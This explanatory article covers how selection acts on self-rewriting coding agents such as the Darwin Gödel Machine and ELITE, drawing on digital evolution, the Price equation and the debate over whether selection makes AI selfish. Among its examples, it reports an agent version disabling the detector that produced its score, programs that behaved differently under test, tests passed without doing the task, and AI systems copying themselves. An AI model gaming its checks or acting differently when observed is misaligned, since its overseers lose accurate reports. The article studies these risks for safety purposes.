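# Selection pressures on AI agents that rewrite and test their own code

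## How an agent loop rewrites and tests its own code

A self-rewriting AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that edits its own source code. In each round of a loop, an agent writes a changed version of itself, an automatic test scores the new version, and the scores influence which versions get edited next. Most of these agents are coding agents, which take a description of a bug or missing feature and change software to address it. Because a coding agent is itself software, it can edit its own code in the same way.

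The process resembles selective breeding. Versions differ from one another, each new version inherits most of its parent's code, and a score affects which versions have offspring. Over many rounds, changes that raise the score accumulate, whether or not the designers intended them. Since about 1990, researchers in the field of digital evolution have studied how similar selection affects much simpler programs, which copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space in a computer's memory. Most measurements of self-rewriting agents date from 2025 and 2026.

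### A fixed model and the code around it

A language model takes in text and continues it. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these normally stay fixed afterwards. On its own, the model cannot open a file, run a program or recall an earlier session. An agent adds ordinary code that does these things. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, meaning everything around the model. It divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many papers call the scaffold a harness.

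In a typical exchange, the scaffold sends the model text containing the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The scaffold parses the reply, runs the tool, adds the output to the text and calls the model again, until a reply names no tool or a time limit runs out. Editing the scaffold can therefore change what text the model receives, which actions it can take, and how its replies are converted into actions, without changing the model's weights.

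Small defects in this code can cause serious problems. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines one agent whose tool for running commands gave the model no sign when a command failed silently. The tool also timed out when a command printed 100,000 lines. After the agent rewrote it, the tool returned all the lines together with the failure code, so the model could detect failed commands even though it was no more capable than before.

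Changes like this add up. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved only the scaffold around a small open model, which stayed fixed. The agent's score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains for three models on held-out tasks, which the agent being improved cannot see. The largest gain was from 40.5% to 61.9%.

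Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, distinguish editing the agent from editing the software it works on, and cover only the first. They exclude AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, because it improves the algorithms and not the system that searches for them. A passed test is evidence about the software tested, but for a claim that the agent has improved, they require a comparison on later tasks between the agent with the change and the agent without it.

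### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic AI systems. Whether an extra tool helps a coding agent, for example, depends on the model's training and on the task. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system changes its own code, runs the new version on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking), and checks the score.

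The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of agent versions, which starts with one simple agent. That agent has one tool that runs commands and another that displays and edits files. The second tool handles only whole files, so changing a single line means writing out the entire file again. In the main experiment, the underlying model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with frozen weights.

A round begins with the draw of a parent from the archive. Any agent with less than a perfect score can come up, and its chance is proportional to a weight:

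$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i-\alpha_0)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

α is the share of test tasks that agent *i* solved, *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code, and *p* is its probability of being chosen as the parent. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 10 and α₀ to 0.5.

The left-hand factor rises with an agent's score along an S-shaped curve that is steepest around 50%, and λ controls how steep. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks gets 0.047 from this factor, one that solves 50% gets 0.5, and one that solves 80% gets 0.95. Between 20% and 50%, where the best scores of the main experiment lay, each extra ten percentage points roughly doubles an agent's chance, or slightly more.

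The right-hand factor gives more weight to agents with few working children, which spreads the search to parts of the archive neglected in earlier rounds. It can outweigh a large difference in score. A 50% agent with nine working children has a weight of 0.05, almost the same as a 20% agent with none. Broken children are not counted, so an agent whose children keep failing keeps its weight, although it leaves no working descendants.

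Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses why the parent failed a task. It receives the parent's source code, the task log, the parent's attempted solution, and the benchmark's private tests for that task with their results. The prompt calls for one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written as a request that a software engineer could carry out. The diagnosing model has access to the private tests, which are hidden from the agent during scoring, so what the tests check can influence the design of the next version. To limit this, the prompt rules out improvements specific to one issue or repository (a project's collection of code).

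The parent then receives the request as an ordinary coding job, except that the repository contains its own code. The edited code is the child agent. This all runs in an isolated environment with a strict time limit.

Testing proceeds in stages because running an agent on 60 tasks from the main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, cost about $350. The benchmark consists of real problems reported on open-source Python projects, and human annotators checked that each is solvable. The child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to establish that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140. These tasks are a narrow basis for judging general coding ability, because the first 60 come only from the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx, and the other 140 only from Django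 and the astronomy library Astropy.

The loop discards any child that does not run or can no longer edit code. It keeps every other child in the archive with its benchmark score, however low. Losing the ability to edit code therefore ends a lineage (an agent version and its ancestors) immediately, while a low score only makes further descendants less likely.

The agent cannot rewrite the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and it does not retrain its model. The design also assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state openly, that an agent that scores better on coding tasks will be better at rewriting itself, since rewriting itself is a coding task. This is reasonable up to a point, but the score only measures work like repairing Django, which is a different job from redesigning an agent.

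### What eighty rounds produced

After 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, an open-source agent that also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The loop's best agent roughly matched the best openly available human-designed agent of early 2025. The run cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks.

A second experiment used Polyglot, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model that attempted the tasks. On the 50 tasks used to guide the search, the starting agent scored 14.0% and the selected agent scored 38.0%. On the full benchmark, they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. Only the selected agent did noticeably worse on the full benchmark, as one would expect if a score used for selection overstates the quality of the version it selects. However, its drop is equivalent to fewer than four of the 50 tasks.

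The edits behind these gains were mostly sensible engineering. Some let the file tool show a range of lines and replace a given piece of text. Later versions made several attempts at a task, used a model to pick the best, and took earlier attempts into account when making new ones. Variants of DGM without an archive, or with an editor that never improved, did worse. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account for general readers by the company that co-developed the system, describes the same improvements and also mentions a version that got a perfect score in a side experiment by disabling the detector that produced the score.

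These results are from 2025, and both models and prices have changed since. In November 2026, Ren and colleagues ran DGM with a newer, cheaper model on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, and the score rose from 60.0% to 86.7%. The run cost about $45 and took about 43 hours, but the evolved agents did no better than the original on two other benchmarks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from September 2026, concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but that nobody has yet demonstrated unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

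### Tierra and Avida

Evolution by natural selection needs variation, inheritance and selection, and it happens wherever all three are present, including in computers. Researchers in digital evolution create these conditions in populations of short programs and record the outcome. Much of what is known in the field comes from two platforms, Tierra and Avida.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the biologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra as a world in which processor time stands for energy and memory stands for material. A run starts with one program of 80 instructions in a block of memory with room for about 60,000. The program finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a free stretch of memory of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, releases the copy as a new program with its own processor, and then repeats the process.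 Ray gave it no other ability. After the system has executed about 400,000 instructions, about 375 such programs fill the memory to its limit of 80%.

From then on, existing programs must be removed before new ones can be created. A routine called the reaper removes programs from the top of a queue that new programs join at the bottom. A program that causes an error moves up one place, so badly functioning programs tend to be removed early, and the rest are removed as they age. A second routine, the slicer, gives programs processor time in turns. Variation comes from random changes to memory, copying mistakes (about one per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied), and instructions that occasionally execute incorrectly.

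Ray also had to invent a machine language for Tierra. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change breaks the program, so selection has few working variants to act on. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, and its programs locate code by searching for matching patterns rather than by exact address, so more random changes leave a program that still runs. The programs cannot spread to real computers because the language exists only on a simulated one.

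In Tierra, a program becomes common by leaving more copies than its neighbours, without any task, target or score. The rules of the world still favour certain traits. For instance, Ray could reverse the direction of selection on size by changing one setting in the slicer, which allocates processor time. Small programs have the advantage if every program gets an equal slice, because they finish copying sooner, but large ones have it if the slice grows faster than the program's length.

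In Tierra, only the owner of a block of memory can write to it, but any program can read and run another program's code, which soon gave rise to parasites.

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, their main addition was to reward programs that perform computations, such as adding two numbers, with extra processor time, which lets them copy themselves faster. The researcher chooses which computations to reward and how large each reward is. In many experiments, the rewarded computations are logic operations on numbers that the environment supplies. *An interplay of resource availability, population size and mutation rate* calls the reward "merit", a quantity that essentially sets how fast a program runs. Avida also gives each program its own simulated hardware and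 protected memory, so by default a program cannot run a neighbour's code as it could in Tierra.

*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a standard Avida run. It starts with a program of 100 instructions, of which about 15 do the copying. The rest do nothing, so mutations can turn them into something useful without disrupting the copying. The population lives on a grid of 60 by 60 cells, each holding at most one program, which limits it to 3,600. Mutations replace, insert or delete single instructions, at an average of 0.85 per program per generation. Each new program goes into one of the eight cells around its parent and replaces any program already there. In other experiments, such as those in *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms*, it can go anywhere on the grid, with a preference for empty cells. In both arrangements, the programs that copy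 themselves fastest take over, and the surest way to copy faster is to perform the computations that the system rewards.

Avida's programs, like DGM's agents, face a test that people chose, but Avida's programs must also copy themselves. The table shows where each system's variation, inheritance and selection come from.

| | Tierra | Avida | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Random changes in memory, copying mistakes, instructions that misfire | Random replacement, insertion or deletion of instructions | A language model diagnoses a failed task, and the parent writes a deliberate edit |
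| Inheritance | The program copies itself into free memory | The program copies itself, and the copy takes over a cell of the grid | The child keeps the parent's code apart from the edit, and the parent stays in the archive |
| Selection | Faster copying and fewer errors, with no set task | Faster copying, with extra processor time for chosen computations | Children that cannot edit code drop out; a high score and few working children raise the chance of becoming a parent |

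## How far natural selection describes these loops

A population with variation, inheritance and selection will evolve, but those three conditions don't determine how much of the change comes from selection. In Tierra and Avida the mutations are random, so nearly all adaptation comes from selection. In a self-rewriting loop, a language model designs the edits, so the agents might get better even if every version left the same number of offspring. An equation from population genetics separates the effect of selection from the effect of the edits. The public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) contain enough data to apply it to at least the agents' scores.

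### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for the change in a population's average trait from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here z is a parent's trait value, w is its number of offspring, and Δz inside the brackets is the offspring's average trait value minus the parent's. A bar and E both mean an average over all parents. The trait can be anything expressed as a number, such as an agent's score or the length of its code. For a habit that an agent either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0, and the average is the share of agents with the habit.

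The selection term, Cov(w,z)/w̄, is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring and negative when they leave fewer. The transmission term, E(wΔz)/w̄, is the average change in the trait from parent to child, counting each parent once per child, and is zero when copying is perfect.

The equation is plain arithmetic. The average trait among the offspring is E(w(z+Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the parents' average, z̄, and substituting Cov(w,z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄ gives the equation's two terms.

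Suppose two of the four agents in a generation skip a time-consuming check, such as rerunning the old tests after an edit (z = 1), and the other two do the check (z = 0). The scoring does not detect the omission, and the time saved lets the agents that skip the check solve more tasks. They leave 3 offspring each, and the other two leave 1 each, for an average of 2. The covariance between z and the number of offspring is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and dividing it by the average gives a selection term of 0.25. With faithful copying the transmission term is zero, so the share of agents that skip the check rises from 50% to 75%, or six of the eight offspring.

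Now suppose that the model writing the edits restores the check in one of every three offspring of the agents that skip it. For those two agents Δz is −1/3, so E(wΔz) is −0.5 and the transmission term is −0.25, which cancels the selection term. Four of the eight offspring skip the check, so the habit stays at 50%, although the test still gives agents with the habit three times as many offspring as the others.

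The model can also make the habit more common. If it copies the habit faithfully and also introduces it into one of the careful agents' two offspring, the transmission term is +0.125, and the habit reaches seven of the eight offspring. The model could even spread a habit that brings no advantage by writing it into new versions often enough. Predicting where a loop will go therefore requires knowing both what the test rewards and what the editing model tends to add and remove.

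### How directed DGM's edits are

In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück found that bacteria resistant to a virus arise by chance mutation before they meet the virus, not in response to it. Biologists call such variation blind, or undirected, because it arises regardless of what selection will favour. An edit in DGM seems directed, since a model studies one of the parent's failures before proposing a change. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested whether the failure actually guides the edit.

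The test works because, when DGM shows the diagnosing model a failed task, it draws that task at random from the parent's failures. If the failure steers the edit, the child should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed. Rong He applied this comparison to 145 edits from six runs: DGM itself, a variant in which the initial agent made all the edits, and a variant without an archive, each on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot.

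In 12 of the 145 cases, the child solved the task shown; chance alone would have given about 16. The repair rate was 8.3%, compared with 11.6% for the parents' other failures. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points. The sample was large enough that a true advantage of 8 points would have been statistically significant with a probability of 0.89. The edits also did not detectably favour other failures in the same programming language or repository as the task shown.

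This does not make the edits blind in the way that copying errors in Tierra are. DGM prompts for a general improvement, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. Early in one run, three failures from two repositories led to the same proposal, which was to let the file tool change a range of lines. Such a change may help with every failure equally, in which case the comparison shows no difference, however good the change is.

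The average effect of an edit also matters. On SWE-bench, children scored 1.1 points higher than their parents on average in the DGM run, 0.7 points lower when the initial agent did the editing, and 0.1 points higher without an archive. A typical DGM edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Averaging over children counts each parent once per child, so these figures estimate the transmission term, with the score as the trait. The DGM estimate is based on 39 children and could easily be off by two points either way, but it is small compared with the run's total rise of 30 points.

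Rong He tested whether selection could have supplied the rest by simulating the runs with edits that had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones, using DGM's own rules for choosing parents. The median best score in the simulated DGM runs was 51%, and the real run reached 50%. Without an archive, each working child replaces its parent whatever its score, so there is no selection on score. In that case the simulation gave 24% and the real run 23%. The simulation took its settings from the same runs, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, and it shows only that selection was sufficient. Children did inherit much of their parent's score difference, as selection requires. A parent ten points above average had children about 6.5 points above average.

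One clear advantage of self-editing was that more attempts produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% did when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the initial agent edited all its descendants. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%. Better agents provided more working candidates for selection, but their edits were not detectably better.

DGM also sometimes replaced the failed task with a goal written by its designers, such as to stop submitting empty solutions. Every working, fully tested child produced with that goal submitted fewer empty solutions than its parent. Across all attempts, including the many that produced no such child, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

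### When the editor sees the failure and the answer

The same paper contains experiments in which feedback did steer the edits. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short page of instructions, then revised the page after seeing one question it had got wrong and the correct answer. The revised instructions corrected the question shown in 52% of cases, compared with 27% for the other failures. But they also lowered the total score by 19 points on average, because 31% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Many of these losses came from rewriting a line that specified the length and format of answers.

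Results were better when Rong He first planted wrong rules in the instructions. In 61% of cases, revisions then fixed the question shown, compared with 24% for other failures. They also raised the score by 5.4 points. Many failures now had a common cause that an edit could remove.

The editing model also handled the planted rules unevenly. One rule told the model to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. After this rule caused a failure, the editor restricted it in five of six cases, and the failures went away. Another rule told the model to write counts as words, so it answered "five" where the marking required "5". None of the twelve revisions prompted by such failures fixed the problem. In six of them, the editor concluded that the model had failed to follow the rule, when following it had caused the error, and two revisions stated the rule more firmly. In terms of the Price equation,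 the editor's changes gave the rounding rule a strongly negative transmission term and the counting rule one near zero, although both rules were harmful.

A second round of experiments kept the failed question fixed and varied what the editor saw. Showing Qwen3-4B the question's own failure, rather than a similar one from the same category, raised the repair rate by 20 points. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the gain was 7 points and not statistically significant. In an agent that worked through a library of helper code, a failure from the same family of tasks was as useful as the task's own, because tasks in a family tended to fail for the same reason.

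Directed repair did not guarantee general improvement. When the instructions contained the planted rounding rule, eight rounds of revision raised Qwen's accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 15 points, and GEPA, a published method for evolving prompts, did about as well. When the instructions were clean, none of the procedures gained as much as one point on average. These experiments differ from DGM in model, task and what the editor sees, so they don't establish which difference explains the contrasting results. They do show that language models can aim an edit.

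### Improvement without task scores

Ren and colleagues built a loop called ELITE that improved without scores. This suggests that selection on scores may not have caused most of the improvement in DGM, because if it had, removing the scores should stop the improvement.

In each of ten generations, the model reads the current agent's source code and a record of earlier changes, and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a concrete limitation in the code. It implements each proposal separately, starting from the current agent. It then compares the seven programs, looks for changes that complement, duplicate or contradict one another, and combines the compatible ones into a single new agent. Fixed scripts check that the new agent compiles, loads its tools and handles tool calls in the right order. If it fails, the current agent stays for the next generation. No version attempts a benchmark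 task until the run is over.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, ELITE raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%, averaged over three runs. DGM reached 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours parents whose descendants do well, reached 88.3% from the same starting agent. On two benchmarks that none of the loops had used, ELITE's agents did better than DGM's, scoring 73.3% against 63.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% against 62.7% on Polyglot. A run took about five hours and cost $8. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE trailed DGM by more on SWE-bench Pro (45.6% against 50.0%) but again did better on the other benchmarks.

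ELITE keeps only one lineage, so each generation has a single parent. With no differences between parents for selection to act on, the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole gain. DGM's 2025 run appears to be near the other extreme.

The quality of the edits may explain much of this. After one ELITE run, Ren and colleagues separately scored the seven edits from its first successful generation. Six raised the score from 60.0% to between 76.7% and 83.3%, and one cut it to 3.3%. Nothing in DGM's old logs suggests that single edits were routinely that good. Those logs come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, whose edits had little effect on average, but this may not hold for current models. ELITE's gains also came early. The combined agent from the first successful generation scored 81.7%, and four later updates added only 5 points in total, probably because the most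 obvious defects were fixed first.

Selection also remained in ELITE. In the run examined, the scripts rejected 7 of 48 separate edits and 2 of 7 combined agents. Without the scripts, the average over the three benchmarks dropped from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the 62.7% of the agent ELITE started from. The model also filtered the edits, carrying over the main idea of 25 of the 41 available to it. Selecting by score would still have helped on the benchmark the scores came from. A variant that tested the seven edits on 30 tasks and kept the best one reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro in a single run, but scored lower than ELITE on the other two benchmarks.

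### Will selection make AI selfish?

The debate about how Darwinian AI development is began with AI systems in general, rather than with coding agents that edit themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between companies and between armies will subject AI systems to natural selection, and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. A system is "selfish" in this sense if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it has any intentions.

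Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the conditions of variation, inheritance and selection, as the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated them. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. He then argues that selection favors selfishness because looser constraints give an agent an advantage. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to do better, and a firm that uses it will tend to beat a more scrupulous rival. Firms will also drop human checks that slow them down. The most influential systems would eventually be those that deceive and seek power, even if some developers build safe ones.

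In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that the conclusion follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, and it has produced many docile, obedient breeds because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. In their view, the argument starts from a minimal definition of natural selection, which covers breeding, but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. Hendrycks cites the Price equation as formal support, but the same objection limits what it can contribute, because the equation holds for breeding as well as for blind selection.

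In "The Selfish Machine?", Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. It is less Darwinian when variation comes in large, planned steps, when lineages borrow from one another, and above all when intelligent agents decide what to keep. For today's AI they prefer the model of domestication, which biologists usually define by who controls reproduction. Domestication does not guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and could breed military AI. Competition need not erode safety either. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become safer because passengers and regulators demand it. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, selection could well make them dangerous.

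In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The researchers distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They give Tierra as an example of an ecosystem and place DGM among techniques that are "edging closer" to one.

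Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), quotes their case at length and disputes the point about DGM. DGM is a breeding programme because people chose the coding benchmarks, success on them largely decides which agents have offspring, and no agent reproduces on its own.

Müller and colleagues also object to the comparison with farm animals. Breeders select cows for milk and maize for size, traits that hardly affect whether people can control them, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". They add that selection continues after a developer has finished with a system, because users, online platforms and criminals keep the variants that suit them. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control, and that selection by many people with different wishes is still breeding. Boudry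 argues that a drive to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) shifted their emphasis in *Reply to Boudry* to what breeders can see. They argued that tests of a complex AI system cover its behaviour and not its inner workings, so they can miss rare but catastrophic failures even when people control every step. They added that current AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. They do not attribute this to evolution but regard it as a possible route into an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged by outward traits, even before anyone understood genetics, and that a deployed language model has nothing to gain from deception because its future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

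Boudry's classification of DGM is more convincing, since the agents cannot change the rules that select them. The run was also tiny by evolutionary standards, with eighty attempts yielding about forty working agents, far from thousands of generations. Nothing in the results suggests a drive to survive or dominate.

But human control of the test does not ensure that people get what they wanted from it. In the example of the four agents, the habit of skipping the check would spread even if people had designed every part of the test, because the test did not detect it. Dog breeders could act against aggression because they noticed it. Breeders have long worked without understanding the mechanism, but this is not very reassuring, because Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous.

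The argument that a model gains nothing by deception fits chatbots better than self-rewriting agents. If code in a DGM agent misled the test and raised the agent's score, later rounds would tend to contain more copies of that code. This is the kind of feedback that Boudry says deployed models lack, although here it occurs inside a breeding programme.

ELITE combines more foresight with less human control. Its changes are planned, and it merges ideas from several sibling programs, so it is less Darwinian than DGM by the standards of Boudry and Friederich. But people wrote only the instructions and the validity checks, and the model determines what the next agent inherits. Boudry and Friederich allow that a self-improving AI could leave human control without coming under blind selection, by planning its own evolution, and they see no reason to expect selfishness from that. Whether people would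 like the results then depends on the model's judgement, which the theory of natural selection does little to explain.

### What would settle it for a given loop

"Breeder" and "ecosystem" name the ends of a range, and a particular loop can be checked for specific features. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose five: whether the system creates new instances by itself, whether its prompts, code or memories persist in later versions, whether it has a way of varying them, whether something selects among the variants, and whether it can reach outside resources such as cloud computers. DGM clearly has inheritance, variation and selection, but an outside program starts each round, and the agents run in isolation.

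What controls copying matters most for the dispute. If an agent can gain descendants only through a score people defined, the loop is a form of breeding. If agent code can add entries to the archive, change the rule for choosing parents or start copies elsewhere, then code that does so will spread whether or not it solves any tasks, and the loop has begun to work like an ecosystem. An agent that can alter the evaluator is an intermediate case, since it can increase its number of descendants without meeting the criterion people chose.

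The number of generations matters too, because small advantages compound. If 1% of agents in a large population have a habit that gives them 10% more offspring than the rest, and copying is faithful, fewer than 3% will have the habit after ten generations, but more than half will after fifty. A short run can therefore look harmless even if the same selection pressure would transform the population over a longer one. In a population as small as DGM's, chance would often outweigh an advantage of this size.

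Researchers can measure how much the editing model counteracts or reinforces such a pressure. To calculate both terms of the Price equation, they need to record each version's parent, its number of working offspring and whether it has the trait. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of this general kind. A large selection term means that the test is driving the trait, so changing the test should help. If the transmission term is larger, the editing model is adding or removing the trait, and a new test may change little. Rong He's figures are enough to do this calculation for DGM's scores. For a habit such as skipping checks, someone would first have to mark which archived agents have it.

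## Passing the test without doing the task

An agent's score can rise because the agent has become better at its task or because it has found another way to raise the score, and selection favors both equally. In DGM, extra points improve an agent's chance of becoming a parent by the same amount whether they come from a better file tool or a loophole in the test.

Loops that rewrite and test code often find a loophole in the test before they find a way to do the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand accounts of evolved programs that surprised the people running them, and observes that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. A loophole may take one change, while the task takes several that work only in combination. Many attempts also make loopholes easier to find by accident. If one edit in a hundred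 opens a loophole, a run of 150 edits has a 78% chance of producing at least one, and selection then favors it for its high score without anyone intending it. Unlike random mutation, a language model can add something like intent, because it can read the code and the instructions, work out what a test checks, and then use a loophole or avoid it.

A program can pass the test without doing the task in three ways. The scoring rule may reward something other than the task. The rule may be sound, but the program may behave differently during the test. Or the program may change the files or logs that the evaluator uses to calculate the score. These problems need different remedies. For example, a better scoring rule does not help if the program can edit the record that the rule is applied to.

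### A score that rewards the wrong thing

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the simple neural networks that turned their joints. To get creatures that walked, he put them in a simulated world with gravity and friction and scored each one by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over instead of walking. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

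A rigid tower of height *h* that tips over moves its centre of mass sideways by about *h*/2, so under this rule any extra height raised the score. Walking is harder to evolve gradually, because a creature needs limbs, joints and a rhythm that work together before it gets far. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse before scoring began, running the simulation without friction or muscle force until its centre of mass stopped sinking. After this change, creatures evolved that shuffled, hopped or crawled like inchworms.

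Correcting a test once is not always enough. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better, but they still did not jump. Each was a long pole with heavy blocks on top. It kicked off the ground, fell head first and swung its foot into the air.

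The same problem occurred with GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution. It generates variants of the faulty program, and those that pass more tests leave more offspring. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg's repaired program passed by returning an empty list every time.

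A list is in order if $a_i \le a_{i+1}$ for every neighbouring pair. An empty list has no pairs, so it meets this condition. Correct sorting also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but the tests did not check this. As Lehman and colleagues put it, people write tests with human coders in mind, and a person asked to fix a sorting program does not throw the numbers away. In another project, the scoring rule limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that used none because they slept forever.

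Sometimes the rule is reasonable but the simulation is faulty. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a score that rewarded low mechanical stress. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so hard that the force value grew too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

Tests can also miss requirements that experts never thought to write down. One evolved lens system easily beat earlier designs and met every formal requirement, but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. Physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got one with all the atoms at a single point. They patched their model, got a second result that broke another physical law, and gave up on the collaboration.

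Coding agents face tests much like GenProg's. SWE-bench scores an agent by whether its changes pass a finite set of tests, so a change can pass and still be wrong. Unlike GenProg, a language model is trained on a great deal of sensible code, so it is unlikely to produce by chance a sorting function that returns an empty list. This makes crude loopholes rarer, but it doesn't help when a sensible-looking change passes the tests without doing the task.

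### Programs that behaved differently in the test

Around 2000, Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates. At such rates, a program can benefit from performing rewarded computations, which speeds up its copying, or from becoming robust, so that mutations harm it less. To study robustness separately, Ofria tried to block every mutation that made copying faster.

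Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. This should have kept copying rates level, and at first it did, but then they began to rise.

The test environment supplied the same input numbers every time, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They did not appear to reproduce in the test, so the system kept them. In the population, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

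A program can do this without any part of it representing that a test is under way. Avida programs read input numbers to compute with them, so a mutation can make copying depend on what a program reads. Without the test, stopping copying now and then would have been a handicap. The deletions made it an advantage because they removed the fast copiers that didn't stop.

Ofria next drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the population, so that programs could no longer use the inputs to detect the test. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The programs now used the randomness of the inputs to perform the rewarded computations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test.

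A simplified case shows when this pays. Suppose that a computation makes copying four times as fast, that every new program takes the test once, and that the system deletes any program that performs the computation during the test. A program that performs it with probability *q* passes with probability 1 − *q* and then copies at an average speed of 1 + 3*q*. Compared with a program that never performs it, its expected number of offspring is

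$$(1-q)(1+3q)$$

A program that always performs the computation leaves no offspring. One that performs it half the time leaves 1.25 times as many as the program that abstains, and one that performs it a third of the time does best, with 1.33 times as many. If the computation only doubled the speed, the expression would be (1 − *q*)(1 + *q*), which is never above 1, so performing the computation would give no advantage. A random spot check can therefore work when the speed gain is small and fail when it is large. Ofria's test was weaker than this one because only mutants took it.

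Tracking copying rates along each lineage finally worked. The system removed, in real time, any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Passing one test by luck no longer helped a program, because the system now checked the copying rate that gave it its advantage.

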